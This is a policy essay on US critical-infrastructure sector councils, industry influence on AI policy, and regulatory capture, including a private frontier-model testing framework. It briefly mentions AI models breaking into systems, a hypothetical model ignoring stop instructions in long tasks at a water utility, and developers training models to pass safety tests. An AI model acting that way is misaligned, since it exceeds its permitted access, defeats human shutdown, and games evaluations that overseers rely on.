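Companies run most infrastructure, so they know more than officials about how it works, what attacks it faces and what damage a successful attack would do. John Riggi, who advises the American Hospital Association on cybersecurity and once worked on the FBI's partnerships with industry, made this argument to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025) notes that the government also often needs companies to judge whether a new security measure is feasible.

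Officials have long lacked such knowledge. In interviews for GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2006), some leaders of the new councils complained that DHS staff changed often and did not understand how infrastructure operates. Four years later, GAO found that federal agencies "lack an understanding" of the sectors they work with, according to Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010).

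A run of technology outages in late 2026 shows why industry's knowledge matters for AI. In *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*, Starks (2026) reported that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, knew of no cyberattack behind a recent halt to flights. Starks has also reported a growing consensus that companies' efforts to patch flaws discovered by AI contributed to the outages. A federal agency can tell a hospital which flaws are most dangerous, but the hospital's engineers are more likely to know which patch would stop its laboratory machines.

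One objection is that companies' knowledge is incomplete too. The hospital whose sepsis software began to miss patients did not notice for weeks. Eight telecommunications companies set up a new information-sharing center in May 2026 because "no single company has full visibility into every threat", MeriTalk reported. Another objection is that officials could learn much of what companies know by hiring engineers, inspecting plants or requiring reports.

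But inspectors tend to ask about problems they already suspect. Nobody would have asked the electricity company about the two switching commands its operator cancelled unless they knew that AI tools could misread new sensors. Expertise also takes years to build. Michael Daniel, the former White House cybersecurity adviser, told Cybersecurity Dive that the staff who left the government in 2025 had learned a lot about their sectors and would be hard to replace.

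An agency that has lost its electricity specialists needs the utilities' advice more than before, but relying on that advice is also riskier because the agency is less able to tell when the utilities are wrong.

### What stopped when the exemption ended

Companies were wary of sharing their weaknesses long before anyone asked them about AI. Council leaders told GAO in 2006 that companies feared the government would release the information or competitors would see it. Some also worried about being sued for not disclosing a weakness earlier.

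From March 2025 to July 2026 the councils had no exemption from FACA, which makes the period a rough test of how much a private setting matters. In mid-2025 Cybersecurity Dive interviewed four former senior officials and 14 representatives of the health, water, energy and telecommunications sectors. Many of the representatives said operators had sharply reduced their sensitive conversations with the government.

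The oil and gas industry refused to pass on the findings of its cybersecurity working groups until it had CIPAC's protections back. Companies did not know what they could safely say, a doubt that an energy representative described as "Are we sharing too much?" The industry cancelled its spring meeting with the government for that reason.

Telecommunications companies paused research on using AI to analyse threats, which was the only AI project mentioned in the interviews. They also froze a joint project with the National Security Agency on attacks by foreign governments, at a time when Chinese hackers had broken into several of their networks. A task force on technology supply chains, which CISA led with the two industries most involved, cancelled its high-level meetings week after week.

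Government and industry continued to share information in other ways. Riggi said that the FBI's exchanges with hospitals were still "very robust". CISA and the intelligence agencies continued to hold monthly classified briefings for industry officials with security clearances. The former CISA official writing in CyberScoop notes that the Energy Department and the National Security Agency had their own centers for working with companies, though none replaced the councils as a regular forum.

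Companies will therefore share some of what they know without a council exempt from FACA. Most of the surviving channels let a single company report or receive information, which FACA never prevented. The evidence better supports a weaker version of the premise, that companies want privacy when several of them meet with officials to discuss their weaknesses and agree on what to do.

Even that version is hard to prove, because the government changed so much else at the same time. CISA was losing staff, and new travel restrictions kept officials from industry events. For some of the losses, the end of CIPAC is not even the most likely cause:

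| What changed | What the sector blamed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas companies withheld their findings and cancelled a meeting | The loss of CIPAC's protections | Little, since the companies tied their refusal to CIPAC |
| Telecommunications companies paused AI research and a project with the National Security Agency | The loss of CIPAC | Possibly wider disruption in the agencies |
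| The supply chain task force stopped meeting | The loss of CIPAC | Staff losses at CISA, which helped lead it |
| Regular cybersecurity meetings between hospitals and the health department ended | The new administration | The department was restructuring the office responsible |
| A project with CISA on attacks against gas pipelines stalled | Bureaucratic problems | The problems began in late 2024, before CIPAC ended |

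The 2015 information-sharing law also lapsed in the autumn of 2025 (FDD 2026), so a company that kept quiet that October could have been reacting to the lapse or to the end of CIPAC in March. The people Cybersecurity Dive interviewed mostly spoke anonymously, and they wanted CIPAC back, which gave them some reason to emphasise the damage. Nobody seems to have counted companies' disclosures before and after March 2025, or identified an attack that a council meeting would have prevented.

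Some companies may also have stopped talking because they thought they had lost a liability protection that CIPAC never gave them. A former DHS official told CyberScoop's *Sources* that CIPAC had shielded companies from liability when they spoke to a group, while the 2015 law covers only conversations between one company and the government.

The legal protection did not exist, but belief in it still affected what officials heard, because a company lawyer who believed in it would have advised more caution once CIPAC was gone. DHS might have restored some candour with little effort by giving clearer legal advice. That advice could also have made executives less candid, if they realised how exposed they had been for 19 years.

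The months since July 2026 could provide a better test, because DHS restored the exemption while CISA was still short of staff. If the oil and gas companies start sharing their findings again, that would be good evidence that the exemption mattered. If they don't, the result will be harder to interpret, because Smart Cities Dive reported that some in industry still feel legally exposed under the new framework.

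### What companies built instead

In February 2026, nine large companies launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a non-profit that plans for crises affecting several sectors at once. It lists its founders as AIG, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, JPMorganChase, Lumen Technologies, Mastercard, Southern Company and Xcel Energy. The alliance grew out of a working group of energy, finance and telecommunications executives that had existed for more than a decade.

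*New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) attributes the alliance partly to companies' loss of faith in federal help. The alliance's leaders were also frustrated that each sector planned mostly for itself. A bank's plan for a cyberattack and a utility's plan for a hurricane may both be excellent, but neither helps much if the two happen at once and the bank's data centre loses power.

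In its first 18 months, the alliance plans to study which services several sectors depend on, such as GPS satellites and undersea cables, and to work out who makes decisions in a national emergency, according to Utility Dive. It also plans to help the government act against attackers and to advise policymakers on laws and regulations. The alliance was also working with CISA to extend the agency's instructions for responding to cyberattacks to cover cooperation between sectors.

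The alliance did this work while no exempt framework existed, which is evidence that companies will give the government some help without one. But a plan for keeping the power on is less sensitive than a list of the weaknesses in a company's network. The alliance's leaders still wanted a replacement for CIPAC. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, warned that private alliances lack immunity from antitrust law and access to the government's intelligence. He is right about the intelligence, but CIPAC had not provided antitrust immunity either.

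A second non-profit, the Center for Cross-Sector Coordination, opened in April 2026 under Kelly Rae Murray, the former CISA official who later wrote about ANCHOR-CI. HSToday's *Amid Rising Cyber and Physical Threats, Center for Cross-Sector Coordination Launches* (2026) describes it as open to all 16 sectors and to companies that sell them technology. The center offers training, security tools, and a place where government agencies can talk to companies from different sectors.

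CISA also bypasses the councils by talking directly with about 100 companies. According to Starks, the agency began with companies whose services matter most to the economy, public health and national security. It then used five to six years of intelligence to pick those that foreign hackers seemed interested in. If a port makes the list, CISA also wants to hear from the port's electricity and telecommunications suppliers.

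These talks draw on the same knowledge as a council and need no FACA exemption. They are probably a better way to find out how a particular port would cope without power, but a council or a trade association is better for finding out whether 3,000 small hospitals have the same problem with an AI product.

### Whether the councils speak for their sectors

For an early review between October 2005 and August 2006, GAO interviewed officials responsible for all 17 sectors that then existed and the leaders of 15 industry councils. It concluded that most councils were generally representative. The water council, for example, included both a national association and local utilities.

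But GAO spoke to the people who ran the councils, not to companies that had stayed out. These leaders described large differences between sectors. Nuclear companies resemble each other and had worked together for years, while health care is so varied that its council was still working out who should belong.

For *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2007), GAO interviewed representatives of all 32 councils, 17 from government and 15 from industry. Seven said they had trouble finding or keeping industry members, which limited how well the councils could represent their sectors. The health representative said the first step in carrying out the sector's plan was to make people aware that the council existed.

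Koski (2011) found the same pattern in *Committed to Protection* without relying on asking council leaders. The study used federal budgets, congressional hearings, laws and records of the sectors' attention to infrastructure protection to see where DHS had built real commitment. DHS had succeeded mostly in sectors that were already involved in protecting infrastructure. Creating a council did much less for industries whose companies had little in common except that DHS considered them critical.

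The health council has since become one of the most active on AI, so a council that starts weakly can improve. But in 2026 the former CISA official in CyberScoop, who had worked with or alongside the councils for more than a decade, described similar problems. Membership could be "stagnant", newcomers faced barriers that varied with each sector's rules, and the quality of the advice was uneven. This is one person's judgment, but that person wants this kind of partnership to work.

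A council can be useful without perfectly representing its industry. If three engineers from large utilities find a dangerous fault in an AI tool, officials should listen even if no small utility took part. Representation matters more when the council recommends a fix for everyone, because the fix may suit a company with 40 engineers and be impossible for one with two. Officials can make better use of an unbalanced council's advice if they know who wrote it and who was missing.

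ANCHOR-CI could help with this. According to Smart Cities Dive, DHS says that its councils must include members of different sizes and from different places, and that regional councils must give rural operators access. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) recommends that CISA publish its criteria for membership and explain its choices. That would also let companies check whether CISA was choosing members for their knowledge or because they were easy to work with.

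The leaders of the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure want members with enough money and staff to contribute to projects, and plan to consult small utilities separately. This may produce better work, but the founders include no hospital or water utility, and small utilities have less influence when they are consulted on a finished plan than when they help write it.

### Whether the advice improves decisions

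The evidence is weakest here, partly because researchers have mostly studied whether the partnership was active and whether people liked it. In GAO's 2007 interviews, 10 of the 32 council representatives considered their sector's new security plan useful and eight did not. Some of the critics said the plan left out important partners, especially companies, and others said their sector had already progressed well beyond it.

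GAO also examined nine of the 17 plans. Eight did not say how the sector would encourage owners to assess their risks, although the national plan required it and most of the work was voluntary. Only the water plan covered people, physical equipment and computer systems. GAO could not tell how far DHS could use the plans to find weaknesses that affected several sectors.

DHS officials thought the main benefit was that companies and agencies got to know each other while writing the plans. These relationships are valuable because a hospital under attack needs to know whom to call, but they aren't evidence that the advice led DHS to spend money or set priorities more wisely.

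A 2010 GAO survey found disappointment in both industry and government. Only 27% of 56 industry representatives said they were getting timely and useful threat information to a great or moderate extent, and 16% reported access to classified information, according to ExecutiveGov. Four of the five government councils surveyed were satisfied with the information and commitments they received from industry. The exception was information technology. Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber partnership still eludes government and industry* (2010) reported that officials in that sector said companies provided only one of the ten services they expected. The survey is old, but it is a reason for caution about information technology, the sector now closest to the AI developers.

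Koski later analysed 77 GAO reports from 1998 to 2011. According to the Intersector Project's *Research to Practice*, he found that DHS encouraged its partners to manage risk but gave them no specific tasks and had no system for checking how well they did. Some of the secrecy also came from agencies such as the Defense Department, which did not want to tell partners about their own weaknesses because they believed that only their staff had the expertise to fix them.

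Public-private collaboration on security had not improved much by 2023. Brooks, Fixler and Montgomery (2023) wrote *Revising Public-Private Collaboration to Protect U.S. Critical Infrastructure* for CSC 2.0, the successor to a cybersecurity commission that Congress had created. They judged the sector risk management agencies' performance "inconsistent at best and wholly deficient at worst" and found that voluntary security partnerships were not delivering the results the country needed. But they concluded that the general approach was still the best available.

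Those findings are compatible if the fault lies mainly with the government. Good advice can't improve a decision if the agency has nobody to read it, and Brooks and colleagues wanted Congress and the administration to give the agencies more resources and hold them accountable. But they defended an approach that combined voluntary cooperation with regulation and financial incentives, so their report supports listening to companies much more than leaving safety to them.

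Companies have influenced policy. According to Utility Dive, the executives' group that became the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure helped shape the original commission's recommendations. But that group was separate from the sector councils, and its influence alone doesn't show that the resulting policy was better.

CSIS's *Public-Private Partnerships for Critical Infrastructure Protection* found that partnerships built around a project generally did better than those built around a continuing process, because they had clearer goals, a deadline and more support from senior leaders. The health and finance councils' AI guides fit this finding, since groups of specialists wrote them on defined subjects.

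The federal government has not undertaken a comparable project on AI risk since the 2024 assessments. According to GAO, DHS expects to act on GAO's recommendation about those assessments by March 31, 2027. Until then, there is no sector assessment that a council's submission could improve, however good the submission is.

### How far the argument carries over to AI

The argument is strongest for AI that operators already use. Operators such as hospitals and utilities see its failures first, and others with the same product can check what they report. A council that collected these reports would be useful even if its policy recommendations were mediocre.

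The case for relying on industry's knowledge is weaker for the dangers of a new frontier model. The government depends on the developer's knowledge even more than it depends on a utility's, because the developer holds most of the evidence. But most of what is known about candour comes from operators worried about exposing weaknesses to attackers. A private meeting would protect a developer from the public, but a frank account of its model could still delay the release.

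Developers do not always need privacy to share embarrassing facts. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta publicly disclosed break-ins by their own models, though outsiders cannot know what the companies left out.

Representative companies are easier to find in frontier AI, because a handful of developers build the leading models and officials can speak to all of them. But the developers' claims are harder to check. If one utility says a pump controller is unsafe, officials can ask another utility that owns the same controller. To check a developer's claim that an unreleased model is safe, officials need access to the model and people who can test it.

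Some risks also depend on facts that are split between the developer and the operator. Suppose a developer finds that its model ignores an instruction to stop in about one of every 1,000 long tasks. That may seem tolerable in an office, but a water utility that uses the model for 50 such tasks a night could expect a failure about every 20 nights, if its tasks resemble the ones in the test. The developer doesn't know that only one person is on duty at night, or whether a mechanical valve would stop the tank from overflowing. The utility knows both but has never seen the test result. A council made up only of water utilities could therefore describe the valve but couldn't estimate how often it would be needed.

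## The case that industry gains too much influence

Critics of the sector councils argue that members have a stake in what the government decides, and that their advice moves policy in their favor. For example, a utility that explains to officials how its valves work would also have to pay for new ones. The people who would suffer from a bad decision do not attend the meetings. Because the meetings are private, nobody outside can notice a slant in the advice and correct it.

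Most of this argument would also apply to advice that companies give in public. Only the last premise is about the advice being private, so it matters most in deciding whether the councils should be exempt from FACA. The second premise is the hardest to prove, and without it the others describe only a risk.

### What counts as capture

Critics call this harm regulatory capture, which occurs when public policy shifts towards the interests of the industry it should govern. In the classic version, which the economist George Stigler described in 1971, established companies welcome strict rules because the rules keep out new competitors.

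*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition of capture that also covers rules that are too weak. Under this definition, a policy outcome counts as capture only if industry influence brought it about and it harms the public interest. This excludes sensible policies that companies persuaded the government to adopt and bad policies that officials came up with on their own.

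The researchers held 17 interviews, one with a group, in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, some in Europe. They showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel | Interviews naming it (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
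| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby, hold private meetings and invite officials to dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund research or supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold awkward facts and release flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives |
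| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor articles and cultivate journalists |

Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors.

The counts measure how often a channel came up in the interviews, not how much influence it had. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. All the interviews predate the current administration.

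Advisory councils barely featured in the study by Wei and colleagues, though it noted, based on one expert's comments, that too many industry members on such councils could make capture easier. But another expert said that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments often defer to it. That expert was talking about trade associations, but sector councils exist to produce that kind of consensus.

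*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and broader study. It lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 cases of them in 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common were claims that regulation is excessive or stifles innovation, and breaches or contentious readings of existing laws. The list is a useful guide to what to look for, but a news report that an executive complained about regulation doesn't show that any official listened. The 249 cases are therefore stronger evidence that companies tried to influence policy than that they succeeded.

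### Members have a stake

The case starts from a premise few people would dispute, which is that officials usually realise they don't understand a technology and turn to people who do, most of whom work for companies with an interest in the answer (*Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Federal ethics law allows committee members to have such an interest if they serve as representatives, as council delegates usually do.

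Council members don't all have the same interests, however. Hospitals want suppliers to tell them more about the AI they sell, and suppliers are wary of doing so. A council that includes both therefore has some protection against one-sided advice on questions that divide them, such as who should pay when a product fails, but not on questions where their interests coincide. A compulsory test of hospital AI, for example, would cost suppliers money and take up hospitals' time, and the health and finance councils both prefer voluntary frameworks.

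*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues in industry's defense that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to shut out competitors, and that many other groups would try to sway an AI regulator too, including universities, lawyers, media companies and the health care industry. The first point is a fair reply to Stigler's version of capture, but it doesn't address the experts' fear of weak rules. The second matters because self-interest can also produce too much caution. A medical association, for example, might call an AI tool unsafe partly because the tool threatens its members' income.

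### Whether advice moves policy

Nobody has measured how often agencies follow the sector councils' advice, so the best evidence comes from committees that work in public. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on new drugs and on drug safety. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared the votes from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's later actions, which matched 262 of 298 votes (88%).

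Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for what looks like a lot of influence. The advisers may have persuaded the agency, or they may have predicted what it would have done anyway. The agency may also have set up the committee to get the answer it wanted.

The FDA could pack an advisory panel by adding temporary members for a particular meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that temporary members made up half of the voters. Their recommendations matched the agency's decision at 87.5% of meetings, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, a difference that could be due to chance. This is mild evidence against packing, but it doesn't rule it out, because the agency also helps choose the permanent members.

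The FDA has also overruled its advisers more often when they urged caution than when they supported approval. It eventually approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that a panel had voted against, but turned down only 5 of the 147 that a panel had supported. Some of the 20 approvals came years later, when there may have been new evidence. Even so, this pattern fits poorly with the idea that advisers push a reluctant government into approving things. Most of these advisers were independent experts, however, and a council of companies might be less cautious than the government.

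A closer comparison is the committee that advises the Transportation Security Administration on aviation security, whose members include airlines and airports. The agency adopted 26 of the committee's 28 recommendations in 2015, according to *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020). That figure doesn't show how many of the 26 the agency would have carried out anyway, or whether any of them cost the airlines much.

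*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mixed research on public comments, which anyone can send to an agency about a proposed rule. Early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than others. Later studies, with more data, found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters had disproportionate influence on final rules. A study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 then found that agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time when they cited a comment. Agencies often cite comments from powerful groups in order to reject them in a way that will stand up in court.

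Tran and colleagues also used AI models to identify the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it.

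The researchers conclude that public comments alone give little support to the capture argument. But they measured what commenters supplied, not what officials did with it. A company that can talk to officials in private may also have less reason to put its best evidence in a public document.

The councils' advice binds no one, as their defenders point out, and this limits how much harm a bad recommendation can do. Still, voluntary guidance can become an expectation, as may happen when bank examiners start to use the finance council's AI framework. An agency with no engineers may also adopt a council's draft because it has no other. Agenda-setting is even harder to guard against. If a working group drops a proposed duty to warn customers of a dangerous fault before its text reaches the Energy Department, officials may never consider the idea, and there will be no rejected proposal for anyone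 to find later.

Another reply is that companies would talk to officials with or without a council. In *Bureaucratic Revolving Doors*, Lee and You tracked officials at the US Trade Representative's office and the companies connected to them. Companies with a connection inside the office spent less on lobbying and took less part in its advisory committees, presumably because they no longer needed them. Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang studied the Obama White House's visitor logs and, according to a summary by Economics21, found that visits improved companies' share prices or helped them win government contracts.

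Abolishing the councils would not end industry's influence, and might shift more of it to companies with personal connections in government. A small electricity cooperative has no contacts in the White House, but its trade association may have a seat on the council. This is a good reason to keep a formal channel, but it doesn't justify closing the channel to everyone else.

### Who is not in the room

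Patients whose sepsis was missed by a hospital's software have no delegate on the health council, and households have none on the electricity council. The councils are exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), so they don't have to offer either group a seat.

The federal committees that advise on trade show how one-sided membership can become. *Business Interests Dominate U.S. Trade Advisory System* (2023), a count by the American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, found that 84% of the advisers represented business. More than 400 corporate advisers could read draft trade texts that the public could not see. Common Dreams, which republished the release, adds that 14 of the 16 advisers associated with the technology sector represented corporate interests, and none came from a consumer, civil rights or union background. Seat counts are fairly reliable even when they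 come from a group with a cause, but they can't establish that negotiators did what the advisers wanted.

FACA does not guarantee balance even where it applies. *Twisted Advice*, an older report by the consumer group CSPI, found that members with industry ties dominated many of the committees that give policy advice. The Center for Public Integrity blamed court rulings that let agencies hear industry-dominated groups without open meetings. Yet *The Federal Advisory Committee Act and Public Participation in Environmental Policy* (Long and Beierle, 1999) lists limiting the unbalanced influence of special interests among the act's main successes. Both judgments can be right if the law reduced the problem without ending it.

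The usual reply is that government officials also attend the meetings, and that their job is to speak for the public. In a joint meeting, for example, the Department of Health and Human Services should consider the interests of patients. This division of labour is reasonable when the department has people who know what patients would ask, but less so when it has few staff for the work.

Companies also have their own reasons to avoid harming their customers. A hospital doesn't want patients to die, and a utility loses money in a blackout. But their interests differ from their customers' when prevention costs money and the harm is rare or hard to trace. The hospital would have had to pay to retest the sepsis software after it changed its record system, while the benefit would have gone to patients who would never have known they were at risk.

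### The testing framework that nobody outside can read

On August 4, 2026, officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies at the White House on the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The companies agreed to the framework. The administration did not plan to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

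The smaller developers' complaint is about markets as much as safety. Reports suggested that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. Someone familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or the security risk. The framework appeared to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and companies that work with these models were unsure whether they could submit one.

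Being left out could help these companies, since they would face fewer hurdles while they try to catch up, but they could also lose customers. Suppose a small developer offers an open-weight model to a hospital group, and the group's purchasing committee asks whether the government has reviewed it. A large competitor can say yes, while the small developer has to say no and cannot show the committee the rules that explain why its model wasn't reviewed.

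On September 9, a coalition of 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to release the framework. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), warns that a framework known only to the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. It adds that Congress is writing its own AI rules and needs to know what the administration is doing.

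There are security reasons for withholding some information about the tests. A hostile government would learn from a published list which abilities American officials fear most, and a developer could train its model to do well on those tests. According to an article the Council on Foreign Relations published in July, the results of testing a frontier model can also be valuable to an enemy, unlike the results of inspecting a stockbroker.

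Those reasons apply to the tests and their results. They apply much less to which companies may take part, who decides, how a developer can object and how the government picks the trusted partners who get a model early. The coalition has the better argument here. It accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions and asked mainly for the standards, requirements, structure and operating details. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests dividing the material into public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of what a model can do. It recommends setting those levels from the start, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits.

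It is harder to tell whether the framework is a case of capture. It is voluntary, which suits the developers. But Nolan, citing Axios, reports that the review would also limit access to the model for a company's own employees, which a company is unlikely to request. Someone who could read the framework might be able to tell whom it favours. For now, critics can't show that it serves the largest developers, and the administration would have difficulty proving otherwise.

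### Who answers for a failure

For *Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies*, Carr (2016) studied British and American strategy documents and interviewed officials, infrastructure companies and security firms. She concluded that these partnerships leave it unclear who is responsible for security. This objection would hold even if every company gave honest advice.

Carr's argument starts from the gap between the security a company will pay for and the security the country needs. Government and industry each expect the other to fill it. In 2003 the Bush administration declared that the government could not and should not secure privately owned networks. Industry's position, according to testimony to Congress that Carr cites, was that the government should deal with terrorists, organised crime and foreign states. If a foreign state attacked a private power company,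 each side could therefore hold the other responsible for the defence.

In her view, partnerships can work if the partners share interests or if rules compensate for their differing interests. She writes that this one "has neither shared interests nor rules in sufficient quantity".

AI makes it harder to assign responsibility, because it adds a supplier and often a separate model developer. Suppose the electricity council recommends "appropriate human oversight" of AI tools and the Energy Department repeats the phrase in its guidance. A utility decides that one operator watching six screens is appropriate. The operator misses a bad switching command and a transformer burns out. The utility followed federal guidance, the department took the industry's advice, and the council only made a suggestion. The supplier's contract may limit its liability. Customers without power would struggle to know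 whom to blame, and voters could not tell which official should have done better.

Carr wrote before generative AI and relied partly on anonymous interviews. Her account also fits some sectors better than others. The main power grid has binding reliability standards and banks have examiners, but nearly all federal guidance on AI in infrastructure has been voluntary. Her description of a partnership without enough rules is therefore more accurate for AI in infrastructure than for most of the grid.

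### Advisers who can lose their seats

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes a case in which the regulator itself is the threat, whereas critics of capture usually imagine a strong industry and a weak agency. It cites the change of the federal AI Safety Institute into CAISI as a sign that a government's aims will not always align with safety.

Feinstein and Hemel found evidence that governments choose advisers who agree with them. They used campaign donations to estimate the politics of a random sample of 2,500 people who had served on federal advisory committees between 1997 and 2017. Committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones, although the law requires them to be balanced. Agency heads also used committees more when their career staff disagreed with the president's politics. More than half of the sample had not donated enough for an estimate,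 so the finding describes politically active members better than the rest.

An agency head can usually dismiss committee members at will. DHS did so on Inauguration Day in 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* later reported that about a dozen DHS panels still had no members. The department did appoint new advisers to the Homeland Security Advisory Council.

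Sector councils used to be safer from this pressure, but CISA's director can now remove their members too. The water council might, for example, want to tell CISA that the agency's warnings about AI-powered attacks arrive too late to be useful. Even without a threat from the director, a delegate whose employer values its seat might leave that out or phrase it so gently that nobody acts on it.

This danger can also combine with capture. An agency that wants few rules can choose companies that want the same, then cite their agreement as the view of industry. The record would then omit companies that asked for stricter standards.

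Political control of advisers is partly defensible, since voters elect presidents to change policy. Advisers also don't always give political leaders the answer they want. Under President George W. Bush, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency asked an advisory committee to review a strict limit on arsenic in drinking water. The committee backed the agency's career scientists, and she adopted the limit.

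### How Europe drafted its code of practice

The European Union used a more open method to address a similar problem. Its AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet those duties. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders, could comment on successive drafts from late 2024 until the final version in July 2025.

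Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, still objected in 2025 that the developers had privileged access through their own workshops with the experts in charge. Most other participants were limited to large online meetings and written comments. The Commission had an obvious reason for the workshops, since the developers would have to carry out whatever the code required and knew what was technically possible. That supports asking them about feasibility, but it is a less convincing reason to give them a separate discussion of how strict the code should be.

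Companies also lobbied privately over the AI Act. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior Commission members held in 2023 were with industry. Other interviewees described companies' attempts to narrow the law by exempting open-source models or raising the computing-power threshold for the stricter duties.

| | EU code of practice | US sector council | US testing framework |
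|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the pen | Independent experts | Council members, then officials | Officials |
| Who can comment | Nearly 1,000 participants | Council members and agencies | A small group of companies |
| What outsiders can read | Drafts and the final text | What the council or agency releases | The order behind it |
| If a company ignores it | The AI Act's duties still apply | Usually nothing | Participation is voluntary |

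Because the drafts were public, critics could see a requirement get weaker from one version to the next and ask who had wanted the change. They can't trace a council's recommendation on human oversight this way. But openness also had drawbacks. The final code came more than two months after the legal deadline, and Meta refused to sign it.

Open drafting would suit some American work better than other work. A council could publish drafts of a guide to buying AI without helping attackers, but inviting 1,000 people to discuss which pump controllers accept a blank password could help them. The European code is also backed by a law, so a company that leaves the code still has legal duties. Open drafting of voluntary American guidance would make industry's influence easier to see but would do little about Carr's complaint that nobody has to answer for the result.

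### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for one-sided membership is to give seats to other groups. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes reserving seats for public interest groups on a future AI standards body. Wei and colleagues suggest involving such groups before officials start drafting, because later debate is largely about what is in the first draft. On the health council, a patients' group might have asked early on who tells a patient when an AI tool has contributed to a wrong diagnosis.

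Companies would say less in front of outsiders, so officials might lose some of the candour that the exemption exists to encourage. A council could limit this loss by including outsiders only in policy discussions and holding separate sessions on particular weaknesses. Small charities would also need money to take part, since a guide of more than 100 pages takes weeks to read and answer properly.

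Barring certain people from advisory bodies has worked less well than adding others. In 2010 the Obama administration barred registered lobbyists from federal advisory boards. Lobbyists on the trade committees sued, and after an appeals court ruling the government let lobbyists back in as representatives of organisations, as City Ethics recounts. The ban was also weak because a company that can't send its lobbyist can send another employee with the same instructions.

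Publishing meeting summaries would be much cheaper. After each meeting, CISA could name the organisations present and publish the recommendation and any dissent, then report some months later what it had done in response. It could delay publishing anything about an unfixed flaw. DHS promised something close to this for the Cyber Safety Review Board. Summaries would let outsiders see, for example, if no small hospital took part in advice about small hospitals. They would not show what companies said in informal conversations outside the meetings, and most of the experts in the 2024 interviews doubted that transparency alone could curb industry's influence. Some members might also share their real views only by phone if they knew a summary would be published.

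Industry funding is another source of influence. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that only neutral, non-industry money should pay for defining what counts as safe, while AI companies could pay for shared testing tools. It compares evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the firms whose products they rated.

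The same worry applies on a smaller scale to the health council's supplier guide, since one of its two leaders works for a company that sells risk management software to hospitals. That doesn't make the guide wrong, and he probably knows the subject better than most. Taxpayers or foundations could pay an independent editor to check whether the recommended steps are ones hospitals need or ones vendors like to sell, though the best engineers would still earn more at an AI company.

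Mandatory incident reporting would make the government less dependent on what companies choose to mention. Wei and colleagues suggest reporting requirements as a way to check what industry tells officials. If utilities had to report any AI command that an operator cancelled to prevent damage, the Energy Department could count these cases itself and use the count to check the council's assurance that human oversight was working.

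If the reporting threshold is too low, a utility with three employees will spend too much time on paperwork, and officials will miss the serious reports among the trivial ones. If it is too high, the cancelled commands will go unreported. A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems, since they only have to report what they find. Protecting companies from penalties when they report promptly and honestly would reduce this disincentive, but it would let some careless companies escape punishment.
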